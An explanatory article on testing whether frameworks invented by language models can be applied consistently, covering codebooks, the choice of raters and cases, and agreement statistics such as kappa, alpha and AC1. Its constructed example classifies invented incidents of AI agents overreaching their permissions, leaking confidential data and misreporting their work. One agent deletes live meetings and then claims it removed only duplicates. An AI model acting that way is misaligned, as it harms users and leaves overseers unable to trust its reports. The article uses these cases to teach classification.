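# Testing Frameworks Invented by AI Models: Can the Model Apply Its Own Categories Consistently?

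## What the test is and why reading the framework is not enough

A framework is a set of named categories for sorting cases, such as bug reports by cause, complaints by subject, or patients by diagnosis. When broad categories divide into narrower ones, the framework is a taxonomy. Building one by hand is slow. In *How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) mention a team of software researchers that spent 328 person-hours on two taxonomies of errors in AI-written code. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a framework in seconds. The result usually reads well, with clear names, a one-sentence definition for each category, and no obvious gaps.

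A fairly simple way to test whether the categories are useful for sorting is to have several raters use the framework to sort the same cases independently, then measure how often they agree. A rater can be a person, a model, or a separate run of a model with no memory of the other runs. The model that wrote the framework can therefore be a rater too, in which case the test shows whether it can apply its own categories consistently.

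### Frameworks with and without cases behind them

Suppose a user asks a model for the main types of customer complaint but supplies no complaints. The model writes its answer a word or so at a time, using patterns from its training text. That text contains many complaints and other people's lists of complaint types, so the answer may be sensible. But unless the model looks up some cases, it doesn't go through complaints one by one to see where each would fit, and it has no tally on which to base a choice of five types rather than seven.

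A model can also build a framework from cases the user supplies. Nakashima and colleagues call this the bottom-up approach and evaluate two methods that use it. In TnT-LLM, the model summarises each case, then works through the summaries in batches, proposing and revising categories as it goes. CLIMB turns each case into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the cases whose numbers are close together, and then has models name the groups and arrange them under broader headings. Neither method guarantees that anyone else could use the categories to sort the cases the same way.

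A model also may not use all the cases it receives. Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, gave Microsoft's Copilot five published sets of health-research data and asked for a thematic analysis, a standard method of finding recurring patterns, or themes, in interviews and documents. Copilot drew most of its themes and quotations from the first two or three pages, although some of the datasets were more than 150 pages long. On average, 58% of its quotations did not exist in the data. (The same check failed to find about 15% of the quotations that the human researchers had published.) These runs date from September 2024, so they are poor evidence about current models. *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* (2025) also disputes the conclusion, reporting a new analysis of one of the same datasets in which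 a model roughly recovered several of the human themes. But that comparison relied on the themes' labels and some of their descriptions, so it was also a judgement from reading. Even with these objections, a reader who saw only Copilot's finished themes could not have told that most of them came from the opening pages.

### What experts prefer when they only read

In *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues (2025) asked experts to choose between human and model work. They used 15 interviews with software engineers about well-being, which two experienced researchers had already coded. A code is a short label that captures what matters in a passage, and analysts later group codes into themes. The team then wrote a prompt for a model to code the same interviews and took it through eight versions. The last version included a quality rubric's descriptions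 of top-grade work and required the model to check its codes against them.

Four experts judged the codes for 24 interview segments. All four are co-authors of the paper, but they had no part in designing the study or the prompts. For each segment, they saw the interviewer's question, the reply, and two sets of codes labeled "coder A" and "coder B", without knowing which coder was the model. They picked the set that better captured the meaning and addressed the research question, and wrote down why. For example, one engineer said of the company's diversity efforts that "it's invisible to me", and the experts chose between "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion" and "Not perceiving DEI initiatives".

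The experts chose the model's codes 58 times out of 95, or 61% (one expert declined to judge the last segment). They praised the codes for being concise, specific, action-oriented and well structured. They also found that the codes had depth because they captured metaphors, highlighted tensions and linked the physical and mental sides of well-being. But they complained that some codes overlapped, broke one experience into fragments or misrepresented the speaker.

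The preference for the model is weaker than the 61% figure suggests. All four experts agreed on only five segments, each time in the model's favour. By majority, twelve segments went to the model, six went to the humans, and six were ties. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as twelve to six about one time in four. One expert, who chose the model 20 times out of 23, accounts for most of the lead; the other three together split 38 to 34. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger comparison, found no preference either way. An education researcher compared human and model coding of teachers' messages without knowing which was which, and chose the humans' coding 51.5% of the time and the models' 48.5%. The coders in that study applied a ready-made set of codes rather than inventing their own. Still, it seems safe to say that a model's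 categories can look about as good to an expert as another expert's.

Martinez Montes and colleagues attribute the result partly to polish, because the model's labels were tidy and seemed easier to apply, even where they fitted the speaker's intent less well. In a second round, the experts graded the model's codes on eight criteria, each out of 4. The model's explanations for selecting a passage got the highest average, 3.21, but the experts warned that a strong explanation sometimes masked a weak code. The balance between surface and deeper meaning got the lowest, 2.59. Three of the experts also graded nine finished themes. The weakest, "Supportive Organisational Infrastructure and Leadership", got a median of 3 for its name and 1 for the clarity of its boundaries. A category like that reads well, but it is hard to decide what belongs in it.

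Familiarity and breadth may also make a framework seem reasonable. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) found that models' research proposals followed one recipe, unifying a prominent technical concept with a neighbouring one, and suggests that this is one reason the proposals can seem reasonable. The model in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) produced fewer and much larger themes from interview data than a human analyst did. Large categories are easy to accept because almost any case fits into one of them.

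The preference study is evidence only about how the codes look, because nobody in it sorted anything with them and labels for single passages are not yet a framework. Nakashima and colleagues measured both appearance and use. Three models read taxonomies and scored them on twelve criteria, then sorted software cases with them. The scores only weakly predicted agreement in the sorting. The best of the twelve criteria, little overlap between categories, had a rank correlation of 0.313 with agreement, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The score for specific, well-defined terms had a correlation of 0.183, which could easily be chance.

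Research ideas show the same pattern in a study that took more work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or a model, spending 103 hours on average. Beforehand, reviewers rated the expected effectiveness of the model's ideas at 6.0 out of 10 and that of the human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. That final difference was not statistically significant, but the difference in how far the scores fell was. Although an idea is not a framework, here too the reviewers missed weaknesses that appeared once someone did the work.

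### The logic of sorting new cases

Anyone who offers a framework is claiming that cases of a certain kind differ in particular ways. If the claim is right, two people who have only the written framework should each be able to take a new case and put it in the same category. The test needs people who have only the written framework because its author may be sorting by a hunch that the definitions leave out, and it needs new cases because the ones the author had in mind will tend to fit anyway.

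Artstein and Poesio write in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that if independent raters give consistently similar answers, we can infer that they understood the written guidelines similarly. If the raters disagree, either some of them are wrong or the scheme does not suit the data.

Here is a constructed example. Someone asks a model why AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by themselves, fail at office tasks. The model has no incident reports to work from. From general knowledge, it offers four kinds of failure:

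- Misread Instruction: the agent did something other than what the user asked for.
- Overreach: the agent did more than the user had allowed.
- Lost Thread: the agent dropped part of the task along the way.
- False Report: the agent gave an untrue account of what it had done.

The names in this answer are memorable and don't seem to overlap, and anyone who has worked with such agents can probably think of an example of each. But suppose a company has 100 incident reports and wants to put each one in a single category. In one of them, a manager asked the agent to clear duplicate entries from a shared calendar. The agent deleted a dozen weekly meetings and replied that it had removed only duplicates. One rater files this under Misread Instruction, because the agent took "duplicate" to include repeating meetings. Another chooses Overreach, because nobody had allowed the agent to delete live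 meetings. A third chooses False Report. All three can defend their choice from the definitions above. If three of the 100 reports are like this, the framework needs a rule for mixed cases, but if 40 are, the four categories may barely separate the incidents at all. The company can't find out which is true by rereading the list.

### Reliable, valid, or neither

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent applications of a framework give the same result. Validity is the degree to which the categories capture what their author says they capture. A category's construct is the property or kind it is meant to pick out, which nobody observes directly. For example, a rater has to infer overreach from an incident report that records some deleted meetings and what the manager asked for.

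Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing validity but not a guarantee of it, since two witnesses to an event can share a prejudice and both be wrong. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem on several codes, where their human coders converged on one reading but the blind expert preferred the models' different one. One expert's opinion does not settle who was right, but measuring only agreement between the humans would not have revealed the disagreement.

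Star signs are a familiar example of a scheme that is reliable but not valid. Ten people given a table of dates and a hundred birthdays will assign the same signs, apart from occasional mistakes. Joshanloo (2024), in *The sun's position at birth is unrelated to subjective well‐being*, compared the signs of 12,791 Americans with eight measures of well-being, from depressive symptoms to unhappiness in marriage, and found no meaningful relationship. According to *Astrology Debunked*, a commentary on the study, the signs explained less than 0.3% of the variation in people's answers, and random numbers from 1 to 12 explained just as much. A star sign records the time of year when a person was born, but it doesn't measure the construct that astrologers attach to it.

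A particular concern with frameworks invented by models is confabulated structure, meaning categories that sound like the result of analysis but mark no real difference among the cases. Inconsistent answers are a warning sign, but they can also result from vague definitions of a real difference. High agreement makes confabulated structure less likely but doesn't rule it out, because raters may all be relying on the everyday meaning of the category names. For example, they might file every report that contains the word "forgot" under Lost Thread.

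The test therefore has several steps, and their order matters. The first is to turn the one-line definitions into a codebook, which gives each category a label, a definition, rules for what to include and exclude, and examples. The second is to choose the cases and the raters. In the constructed example, these are the 100 reports and some mix of people, different models and separate runs of the model that wrote the list. The raters sort the reports, and a statistic measures how much they agree beyond chance. That figure means little alone, so the next step is to compare it with the figures for two kinds of baseline, human-made frameworks and deliberately empty ones. Further checks test whether raters follow the definitions or just the names, whether the model can classify examples it wrote, whether it produces the same groups when asked again, and whether the categories are connected to anything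 beyond themselves. The last step is interpretation, which is needed because a poor score can come from the rules, the cases or the raters as well as the categories.

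## Preparing the test: written rules, cases and raters

The one-line definitions in the constructed example leave most of the hard decisions to whoever sorts the cases. The tester has to make those decisions in advance and write them into a codebook. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) offers a useful standard: the codebook should give a person or model enough information to sort a case, with little disagreement between raters.

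### Turning the list into a codebook

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, restructured political scientists' codebooks so that both people and models could read them. Their format separately states what each category includes and excludes, with examples of both. A label alone isn't enough to define a category, because researchers can define even a familiar word such as "protest" in several ways.

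*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a codebook for 29 things that mathematics tutors do when they talk to students. Each category has an explanation, clear examples and clear non-examples. It also has two lists of borderline cases, one of cases that look similar but don't qualify and one of cases that look doubtful but do.

In one of their experiments, a model wrote six questions about each category for experts to answer. They make a good checklist for anyone filling in a codebook:

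- What is the core behaviour, whatever words it comes in?
- What must be present for the category to apply?
- What looks similar but doesn't count, and why?
- How does the category differ from the one that raters most often confuse it with?
- What should a rater do with a case that does several things at once, or shows the behaviour only briefly?
- What about unusual cases that the first draft didn't foresee?

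The fourth question is the source of the most useful exclusion rules. "Leave out unclear cases" gives a rater nowhere to go, whereas a rule that names the nearest neighbour also gives the right answer. Here are two categories from the constructed example, before and after the change:

| | Misread Instruction | Lost Thread |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The agent did something other than what the user asked for. | The agent dropped part of the task along the way. |
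| Definition | The agent acted on a meaning of the instruction that the user did not intend. | The agent took a step to be part of the task but never finished it. |
| Include if | The report shows which word or phrase the agent took in the wrong sense. | The report shows that the agent listed, acknowledged or began the step. |
| Exclude if | The agent did what the user meant and then did something further (choose Overreach). | The agent never took the step to be part of the task (choose Misread Instruction). |
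| Belongs | Asked to move "Friday's meeting", the agent moves this week's. The user meant next week's. | The agent lists three steps: book a room, invite six people, attach the agenda. It does two and stops. |
| Looks similar but doesn't belong | The agent moves the right meeting and also cancels the lunch after it. | Asked to send minutes "to the team", the agent sends them only to the people who attended. |

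The old definition of Misread Instruction covered nearly every failure, since an agent that oversteps or forgets a step has also done something other than what the user asked for. Under the new inclusion rules, raters look for evidence in the report, so they don't have to guess what the agent understood.

Some rules apply to the whole framework, such as the one that defines the unit to be categorized. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* used two consecutive question-and-answer pairs from an interview as its unit. Shorter passages risked losing the context, and longer ones seemed to make the model's output less stable, although the researchers didn't test this systematically. For the company, the natural unit is one task given to one agent, so the company should split any report that covers two tasks before anyone sorts it.

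The codebook also needs a residual category for cases that fit none of the others. He and colleagues added a "None" option to their 29 categories, and the annotation system in *CALICO* (2026) adds explicit guidance on a "No label" option to the model's instructions whenever the codebook contains one. Without such an option, raters have to force every case into a category, and nobody can distinguish the forced choices from the confident ones.

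Finally, the codebook has to state whether a case can belong to more than one category. The company allows only one, so a simple rule for mixed cases like the deleted calendar meetings would be to choose the category of whichever failure happened first.

### Who writes the rules

A low score can come from how these fields are worded, even when the categories stay the same. In a study by He and colleagues, six models sorted 4,032 tutor remarks using different versions of a codebook with the same categories. With the experts' early version, the models' combined answers matched the experts' own labels 53.4% of the time. The two experts then spent about three hours each labelling 60 remarks on which the models had disagreed and explaining their choices. After a model rewrote the rules from those explanations, the match rose to 64.9%. A version that the experts had refined by hand over six months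 reached 57.8%. This was a single project, and the experts already knew the task well when they gave their explanations.

When a model revised the rules from the disagreements alone, with no expert input, the match was 53.1%, slightly below where it started. He and colleagues suggest that a model can only make an educated guess about which side of a boundary a case belongs on. It isn't obvious that anyone can do better when a model invented the framework. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), researchers used GPT-5.5 to help draft codebooks for published studies, then checked every component against the original articles. The company has no original article to check against, so whoever decides that sending minutes to the wrong group is a misreading rather than a dropped step is partly inventing the framework.

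The tester should record who wrote each rule. If a person rewrites half of the codebook the model drafted, a good result is partly due to that person's work, and the test is no longer only of the model's own categories.

### Checking the framework and freezing the text

Before the sorting starts, it makes sense to check for faults that can be found without raters. *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) provides a widely applicable list of these faults. It defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. For example, the paper's first-draft taxonomy of mobile applications has one dimension for timing (synchronous or asynchronous) and another for communication (informational or interactive). Mobile TV is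 synchronous and informational.

Their method alternates between reasoning about the objects and examining them, and stops when certain ending conditions hold. The objective conditions include these:

- The developer has examined all the objects or a representative sample.
- Every characteristic has at least one object under it.
- No dimension or characteristic duplicates another.
- The last round added, merged or split nothing.

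The taxonomy should also meet five subjective conditions. It should be concise, robust enough to tell objects apart, comprehensive, easy to extend, and explanatory rather than merely descriptive.

A framework that a model writes without seeing any cases fails the first objective condition, as do many frameworks written by people. Nickerson and colleagues surveyed 73 papers that proposed taxonomies and classed 24 as intuitive, meaning that the researchers had no explicit method and relied on their own sense of what was reasonable.

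The second condition exposes a fault in the constructed codebook. If raters choose whichever failure happened first, False Report will be nearly empty, because an agent usually gives a false account of something that has already gone wrong. Nickerson and colleagues advise developers to start from the purpose of the taxonomy, and that helps here. The company mainly wants to know when it can't trust an agent's account of its own work, so it reverses the priority. If the agent gave an untrue account, raters choose False Report, even if the agent had simply misunderstood. Otherwise, they choose the failure that happened first. The deleted calendar meetings now go under False Report. (Silence doesn't count as an untrue account, so the agent that never attached the agenda stays under Lost Thread.)

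This rule loses information about what went wrong before the false account. A better design might have two dimensions, one for the work and one for the account of it. But that would be a different framework from the one the model offered, and the company would have to test it separately.

The number of reports in the residual category also matters. Nickerson and colleagues require the characteristics in a dimension to cover every object, and adding "None of these" meets that requirement automatically. If 30 of the 100 reports end up there, the framework meets the requirement but doesn't describe those 30 reports.

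None of their ending conditions requires a second person to sort anything, so a taxonomy can meet all of them and still depend on its developer's private sense of where the boundaries are.

Once these checks are done, the tester freezes the codebook. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, a protocol for business researchers who use models as raters, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) warn about how easy it has become to adjust instructions until the desired result appears. A date and a version number on the codebook make such adjustments visible. If the sorting later reveals a bad rule, the tester can fix it but must test the new version on new cases. In the study by He and colleagues, the disagreements that guided revisions came from one set of 6,595 remarks, and the results were measured on a separate set.

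### Choosing the cases

The model in the constructed example built its framework without any reports, so all 100 count as new cases except any that the company has used as examples in the codebook or in a trial run. Public datasets need more care because the model's training text may include the cases and published categories for them.

Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, adds that the sample must be large enough to represent the diversity of the material. A random sample of the company's reports, or all of them, would be fairest, but a random sample may contain few difficult cases, and a single overall score hides how the raters handled them. Somebody who won't be a rater could mark each report beforehand as clear, near a boundary, or fitting no category. These marks will sometimes be wrong, but they let the tester score each kind of report separately.

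Clear cases mainly test whether the instructions work at all. If raters disagree about an agent that listed three steps and did two, either they aren't using the codebook or two of the categories are practically the same. Cases near a boundary test the exclusion rules, and they are most informative when the tester records which two categories each disagreement involves. Ten disagreements between Misread Instruction and Overreach suggest one bad rule, but if the ten are spread over every pair of categories, the problem is probably more general.

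Cases that fit no category test whether raters will choose "None of these". Some fall outside the framework's subject, such as when the calendar service goes down and the agent correctly reports that it couldn't continue. Others are real failures that the framework has missed. For example, an agent might follow its instructions exactly but book a client lunch at a restaurant with terrible reviews. None of the four categories covers this kind of poor judgement. If raters agree on "None of these", the codebook is working and the framework has a gap. That gap stays hidden if they all choose Misread Instruction as the closest match, even though the agreement score goes up. The company may have few reports like these, so it could write ten more and score them separately from the 100 real ones.

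An easy sample can inflate the result considerably. If raters agree on 95% of clear cases and 55% of boundary cases, a sample with 90 clear cases and 10 boundary cases gives 91% agreement, while an even split gives 75% with the same framework and raters. Results from He and colleagues show a similar effect in real data. They measured how well the models matched the experts using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrongly assigned cases. With the early codebook, the score was 0.66 for the ten categories on which the models disagreed least, 0.30 for the ten on which they disagreed most, and 0.54 overall.

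A sample can also be too difficult. He and colleagues deliberately looked for remarks on which the models disagreed. This is an efficient way to find rules that need repair, but a sample chosen this way would make any framework look worse than it is in ordinary use.

### Choosing the raters

All the raters should get the same frozen text and work independently, as Krippendorff requires. The choice of raters depends on which source of disagreement the tester wants to isolate.

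The cheapest option is to run the model that wrote the framework several times in fresh sessions with identical instructions. A model generates text partly by chance, so its answers can vary between runs, and within-model agreement measures how much. High agreement is easy to reach because the runs share all the model's tendencies and may repeat the same odd reading of a rule every time.

Rewording the instructions, or changing the order of the categories, shows whether that agreement depended on an accident of presentation. The definitions themselves should stay as they are, because a reworded definition may be a different rule. (Replacing the category names is a separate test with a different purpose.)

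Having other models apply the categories shows whether the written rules are enough without their author's habits. It's better to choose models from different companies than to ask one model to play different people, because a role doesn't turn one model into two independent raters, even when it changes the answers. When He and colleagues gave models the profiles and writings of individual experts, including their doctoral dissertations, they got relatively little variation, whereas models from different companies differed much more. When Camuffo and colleagues asked a model which of two businesses was more likely to succeed, its answers as an environmental activist differed from its answers as a founder by 85 percentage points. But an activist and a founder have different interests, and the model had no codebook to follow, while He and colleagues' experts shared a profession and a set of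 rules.

Models can disagree for reasons other than a flaw in the framework. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* cautions that instructions are tailored to the model used to develop them and may give different results on another. A short trial on clear cases should show whether the second model can follow the instructions at all.

People are the most expensive raters, but they provide a check that models can't, because different models learned from much of the same text and may share an understanding of a word like "overreach" that isn't in the codebook. The human raters should not have helped write the codebook. *Inter coder agreement in qualitative coding* distinguishes internal reliability, where only the team that developed a codebook can reproduce its results, from external reliability, where outsiders can. A model's framework needs external reliability if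 anyone else is going to use it.

### Keeping the original conversation out

For the same reason, a model should not sort cases in the conversation where it invented the framework. That conversation may contain explanations, examples and the user's reactions, none of which a later user will have. If the model sorts well with the help of this extra material, the tester has learned little about the codebook.

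The model may also rely too heavily on what it wrote before. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) call this context pollution in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*. In one of their examples, a user asked for code that used one method of analysis and later asked for a different one. The model carried over a setting from its first answer that didn't belong in the second, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when it couldn't see the first answer.

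The evidence that a fresh session makes a model more accurate is rather weak. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. A second review in the original session scored significantly lower, at 21.7%, but a single review there scored 27.1%, which was not significantly different from the fresh session. The paper's first version also reported a clear advantage over the single review, but Song withdrew that claim after excluding a run whose records could not be verified. Finding errors is also a different task from sorting cases into categories. The better argument for a fresh session is that the rater has only the written text to rely on.

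Each report needs a new session, with any memory of past conversations switched off, so that one answer can't influence the next. Raters also shouldn't see each other's answers or the category that the tester expects. In a study by He and colleagues, experts labeled remarks without seeing the models' answers or the category that had led the researchers to select each remark. Removing names from the reports may also help. When Camuffo and colleagues added a line saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed one of the businesses, the model's answers shifted by 12 to 13 points compared with an unknown name.

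### How much the set-up can change an answer

Camuffo and colleagues identify five sources of unwanted variation when models act as raters. They measured these mostly by having models choose between the same two business descriptions, usually 20 times for each version of the question.

- The construct and its rules: asking which business was better written, rather than which was more likely to succeed, moved the answers by about 13 points.
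- The wording and layout: rearranging the clauses of a question without changing its meaning gave answers 8 to 28 points away from those to other phrasings. Swapping in synonyms made a difference of only 3 points, which could be chance.
- The model's own preferences: of six models, one chose the first business every time and another chose it 15% of the time.
- The form of the answer: GPT-4o mini almost always said "no" to a claim when it had to answer yes or no, but leaned towards "yes" when it could answer on a scale.
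- The running of the system and the way researchers combine answers: over 100 identical requests, GPT-4o's probability of choosing the first business ranged from 0.68 to 0.92.

These figures show how far answers can move, but not how far they usually do. A single pair of businesses is only one case, and if the two were closely matched, small changes could easily change the answer. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and most of the questions came without a detailed codebook. Still, the same choices all arise when a model sorts incident reports, so the tester should either hold each one fixed or vary it on purpose.

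The protocol sets three numbers: the number of differently worded versions of the instructions (P), the number of repeated runs of each version (S), and the number of model families (M). For tasks where each case gets a single label, the minimum is three versions, ten runs and one family, or 30 answers per case. The recommended level is three to five versions, 20 runs and two families, or 120 to 200 answers per case. The protocol also calls for fixed rules, a "cannot judge" option, and a record of the exact model version and settings. "Cannot judge" should be separate from "None of these", since a report with too little information is different from a failure that the framework doesn't cover.

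Camuffo and colleagues then combine the answers, usually by majority vote, because they want one dependable label for each text. A test of a framework needs the separate answers, because the tester wants to know how consistent they are. If 11 of 20 runs choose Overreach and nine choose Misread Instruction, the majority vote records only Overreach.

Commercial models also change over time, so the protocol includes an audit set, a fixed group of cases that researchers sort again whenever the model or its settings change. By default, the set has 100 cases, with 60% typical, 30% near a boundary and 10% testing the limits of the rules. Camuffo and colleagues measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. A change in kappa of less than 0.05 is acceptable, but if the change is 0.10 or more, researchers stop to find the cause.

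The company could reasonably use the model that wrote the framework and one model from another developer, with three versions of the instructions and ten runs of each. That makes 60 answers per report, or 6,600 for the 100 real reports and ten invented ones. Two employees who have never seen the original conversation would also sort all 110 reports once, without discussing them.

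## Measuring agreement between raters

Once the raters have sorted the reports, the company has 62 answers for each report, 60 from the models and two from employees. The measures of agreement are easiest to follow with only two raters. The table below shows made-up results for two runs of the model that wrote the framework, both sorting the 100 real reports. Neither run chose "None of these" or "cannot judge", so the table leaves those options out.

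| Run 1 ↓ / Run 2 → | Misread Instruction | Overreach | Lost Thread | False Report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread Instruction | 22 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Overreach | 2 | 24 | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Lost Thread | 9 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 22 |
| False Report | 0 | 2 | 0 | 16 | 18 |
| Total | 33 | 28 | 21 | 18 | 100 |

The runs agreed on the reports along the diagonal (22, 24, 13 and 16), which add up to 75. So the raw agreement is 75%.

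That figure is hard to interpret because raters who never read the reports would also agree sometimes. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, gives an example with three observers who each answer yes or no about 100 subjects. Observers A and B each say yes 20 times, and they agree on about 80 subjects. Observer C says no every time and also agrees with A on about 80. B and C therefore have about the same raw agreement with A, although C may not have looked at any of the subjects.

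### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa corrects for this kind of luck:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, as a proportion of the cases. Pe is the agreement we would expect by chance if each rater kept using the categories as often as before but without regard to the case. Run 1 put 32% of the reports in Misread Instruction and run 2 put 33% there, so by chance both would choose it for 0.32 × 0.33, or about 10.6% of the reports. The same sum gives 7.8% for Overreach, 4.6% for Lost Thread and 3.2% for False Report. Together they make a Pe of 0.263, so:

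κ = (0.75 − 0.263) / (1 − 0.263) = 0.66

The top of the fraction is how much the runs' agreement exceeded chance, and the bottom is the most it could have exceeded chance, so the runs achieved about two thirds of the possible improvement. Kappa is negative if raters agree less often than they would by chance. In the York example, kappa is 0.37 for A and B but 0 for A and C, who agree only as often as they would by chance.

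The 100 reports are only a sample of the incidents that the company will eventually have to sort, and a different 100 would give a somewhat different kappa. The University of York notes give an approximate standard error, where n is the number of cases:

SE = √[Po(1 − Po) / (n(1 − Pe)²)]

For the two runs, the standard error is 0.059. A rough 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.66, is 0.55 to 0.78. Halving its width would take four times as many reports. Extra runs on the same 100 reports can't replace additional reports, because they only give a steadier estimate of how the model treats those 100. The interval also assumes a roughly random sample, so it doesn't allow for a sample with too many easy cases.

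### Krippendorff's alpha

Kappa in this form compares two raters who have both sorted every case. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, explains a more general coefficient that works for any number of raters, even if some answers are missing:

α = 1 − Do/De

Do is the observed disagreement. With unordered categories, it is the proportion of pairs of answers to the same case that don't match. De is the disagreement expected by chance, the proportion of pairs that wouldn't match if we pooled all the answers and drew pairs at random.

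The two runs together gave 200 answers: 65 for Misread Instruction, 56 for Overreach, 43 for Lost Thread and 36 for False Report. The chance that two answers drawn at random match is (65×64 + 56×55 + 43×42 + 36×35) / (200×199), or 0.259, so the expected disagreement, De, is 0.741. The observed disagreement, Do, is 0.25 because the runs disagreed on 25 of the 100 reports. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25/0.741, or 0.66, which equals kappa to two decimal places.

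Kappa uses each rater's own category frequencies, while alpha pools them, so the two coefficients differ when raters use the categories at different rates. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) discusses two neurologists who graded the records of 149 patients by how likely the patients were to have multiple sclerosis. One called 84 of the cases certain, and the other only 44. Even with this difference, kappa is 0.21 and alpha is 0.18, so the choice between them rarely matters much.

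With three raters, a report that gets Overreach, Overreach and Misread Instruction has three pairs of answers, two of which don't match. A report with only one usable answer has no pairs, so it is left out of the calculation. The company can therefore treat "cannot judge" as a missing answer, but it should also publish how often raters chose it. If raters decline to judge the hardest reports, alpha will make the framework look better than it is.

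The company should calculate separate agreement figures for runs of the same model, runs of different models, employees compared with models, and the two employees, instead of one figure for all 62 raters. The raters form 1,891 pairs for each report, of which 870 are two runs of the same model and only one is the two employees, so a single alpha would almost entirely reflect agreement among the models.

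### Which categories the raters confuse

Unlike a single coefficient, the table shows where the problem is. Of the 25 disagreements, 17 are between Misread Instruction and Lost Thread, four are between Misread Instruction and Overreach, and four are between Overreach and False Report.

The neurologists disagreed partly because one of them diagnosed the disease more readily. The two runs don't differ in this way, since their totals for each category are within one report of each other. But eight reports moved from Misread Instruction to Lost Thread between the runs and nine moved the other way, so the model doesn't separate these two categories consistently.

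If the company merges them into one category, the runs agree on 92 reports. Chance agreement also rises, to 0.402, because more than half of the reports are now in one category, but kappa still increases to 0.87.

Merging categories doesn't always have this effect. The University of York notes explain that it raises both the observed and the expected agreement, so kappa can rise or fall. For example, merging Misread Instruction with Overreach would raise the raw agreement from 75% to 79% but lower kappa from 0.66 to 0.62. The runs mostly distinguished these two categories, so merging them discards more real agreement than disagreement.

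The merger that raises kappa to 0.87 has a cost too. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may need clearer instructions, while one that forgets a step may need a checklist. With the merged category, the company could no longer count these failures separately, and 54 of its 100 reports would be in a category that doesn't point to either remedy. Taken to the extreme, a framework with one category would get 100% agreement and be useless. (Kappa would be undefined, since Pe would be 1.)

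The 0.87 is also a little too high, because the company chose which categories to merge after seeing which ones the runs confused. Like any other change to a frozen codebook, the merger needs to be tested on new reports.

### Rare categories

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose the company also asks two runs whether the agent in each report gave away confidential information. Here is another constructed result:

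| Run 1 ↓ / Run 2 → | No | Yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | 92 | 3 |
| Yes | 3 | 2 |

The runs agree on 94 reports out of 100. But each run labels 95% of the reports "no", so we would expect them to agree on 90.5% by chance. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or only 0.37.

In *Nomothetic and idiographic determinants of dietary lapses and adherence*, two coders decided how many separate units of meaning each of 5,190 short texts contained. They agreed on about 92% of the texts, but their kappa was only 0.47.

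The University of York notes show that the mix of cases alone can cause such a drop. If two raters are each right 95% of the time, whatever the correct answer, and make their mistakes independently, the formula in the notes gives a kappa of 0.81 when half of the cases belong in the category and 0.45 when only 5% do. Comparing kappas from samples with different mixes is therefore risky, even if the framework is the same.

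The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a coefficient, AC1, that avoids the drop. It has the same form as kappa but a different chance term:

Pe = [1/(Q − 1)] × Σ πq(1 − πq)

Q is the number of categories, πq is the average share of answers in category q, and Σ means adding over all categories. In the table above, the shares are 0.95 and 0.05, so Pe is 0.095 rather than 0.905, and AC1 is 0.93. For the four-category table, where no category is rare, AC1 is 0.67 and kappa is 0.66.

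In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) call this behaviour of kappa a paradox and present AC1 as an alternative with some better properties. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, makes a similar case using diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of raters diagnosing one disorder, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757.

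AC1 also has a weakness. In the York example, it gives A and B a score of 0.71 but A and C a score of 0.76, so C, who always says no, scores higher than B, who sometimes finds the same cases as A.

The better coefficient depends on what the company wants to know. If it cares how often two runs give the same answer, 0.93 is a fair summary. If it is trying to find leaks of confidential information, the low kappa is more useful, because both runs flagged only two of the eight reports that either run flagged. With so few flagged reports, the approximate 95% interval for this kappa runs from −0.12 to 0.86, so the company needs more reports of this kind before it can draw any conclusion. It makes sense to publish the whole table along with whichever coefficient the company prefers.

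### Cases with more than one category

The company's codebook allows one category per report, but many frameworks allow several. One solution is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate kappa for each. This shows which categories raters disagree about, although many may be too rare to give a stable value.

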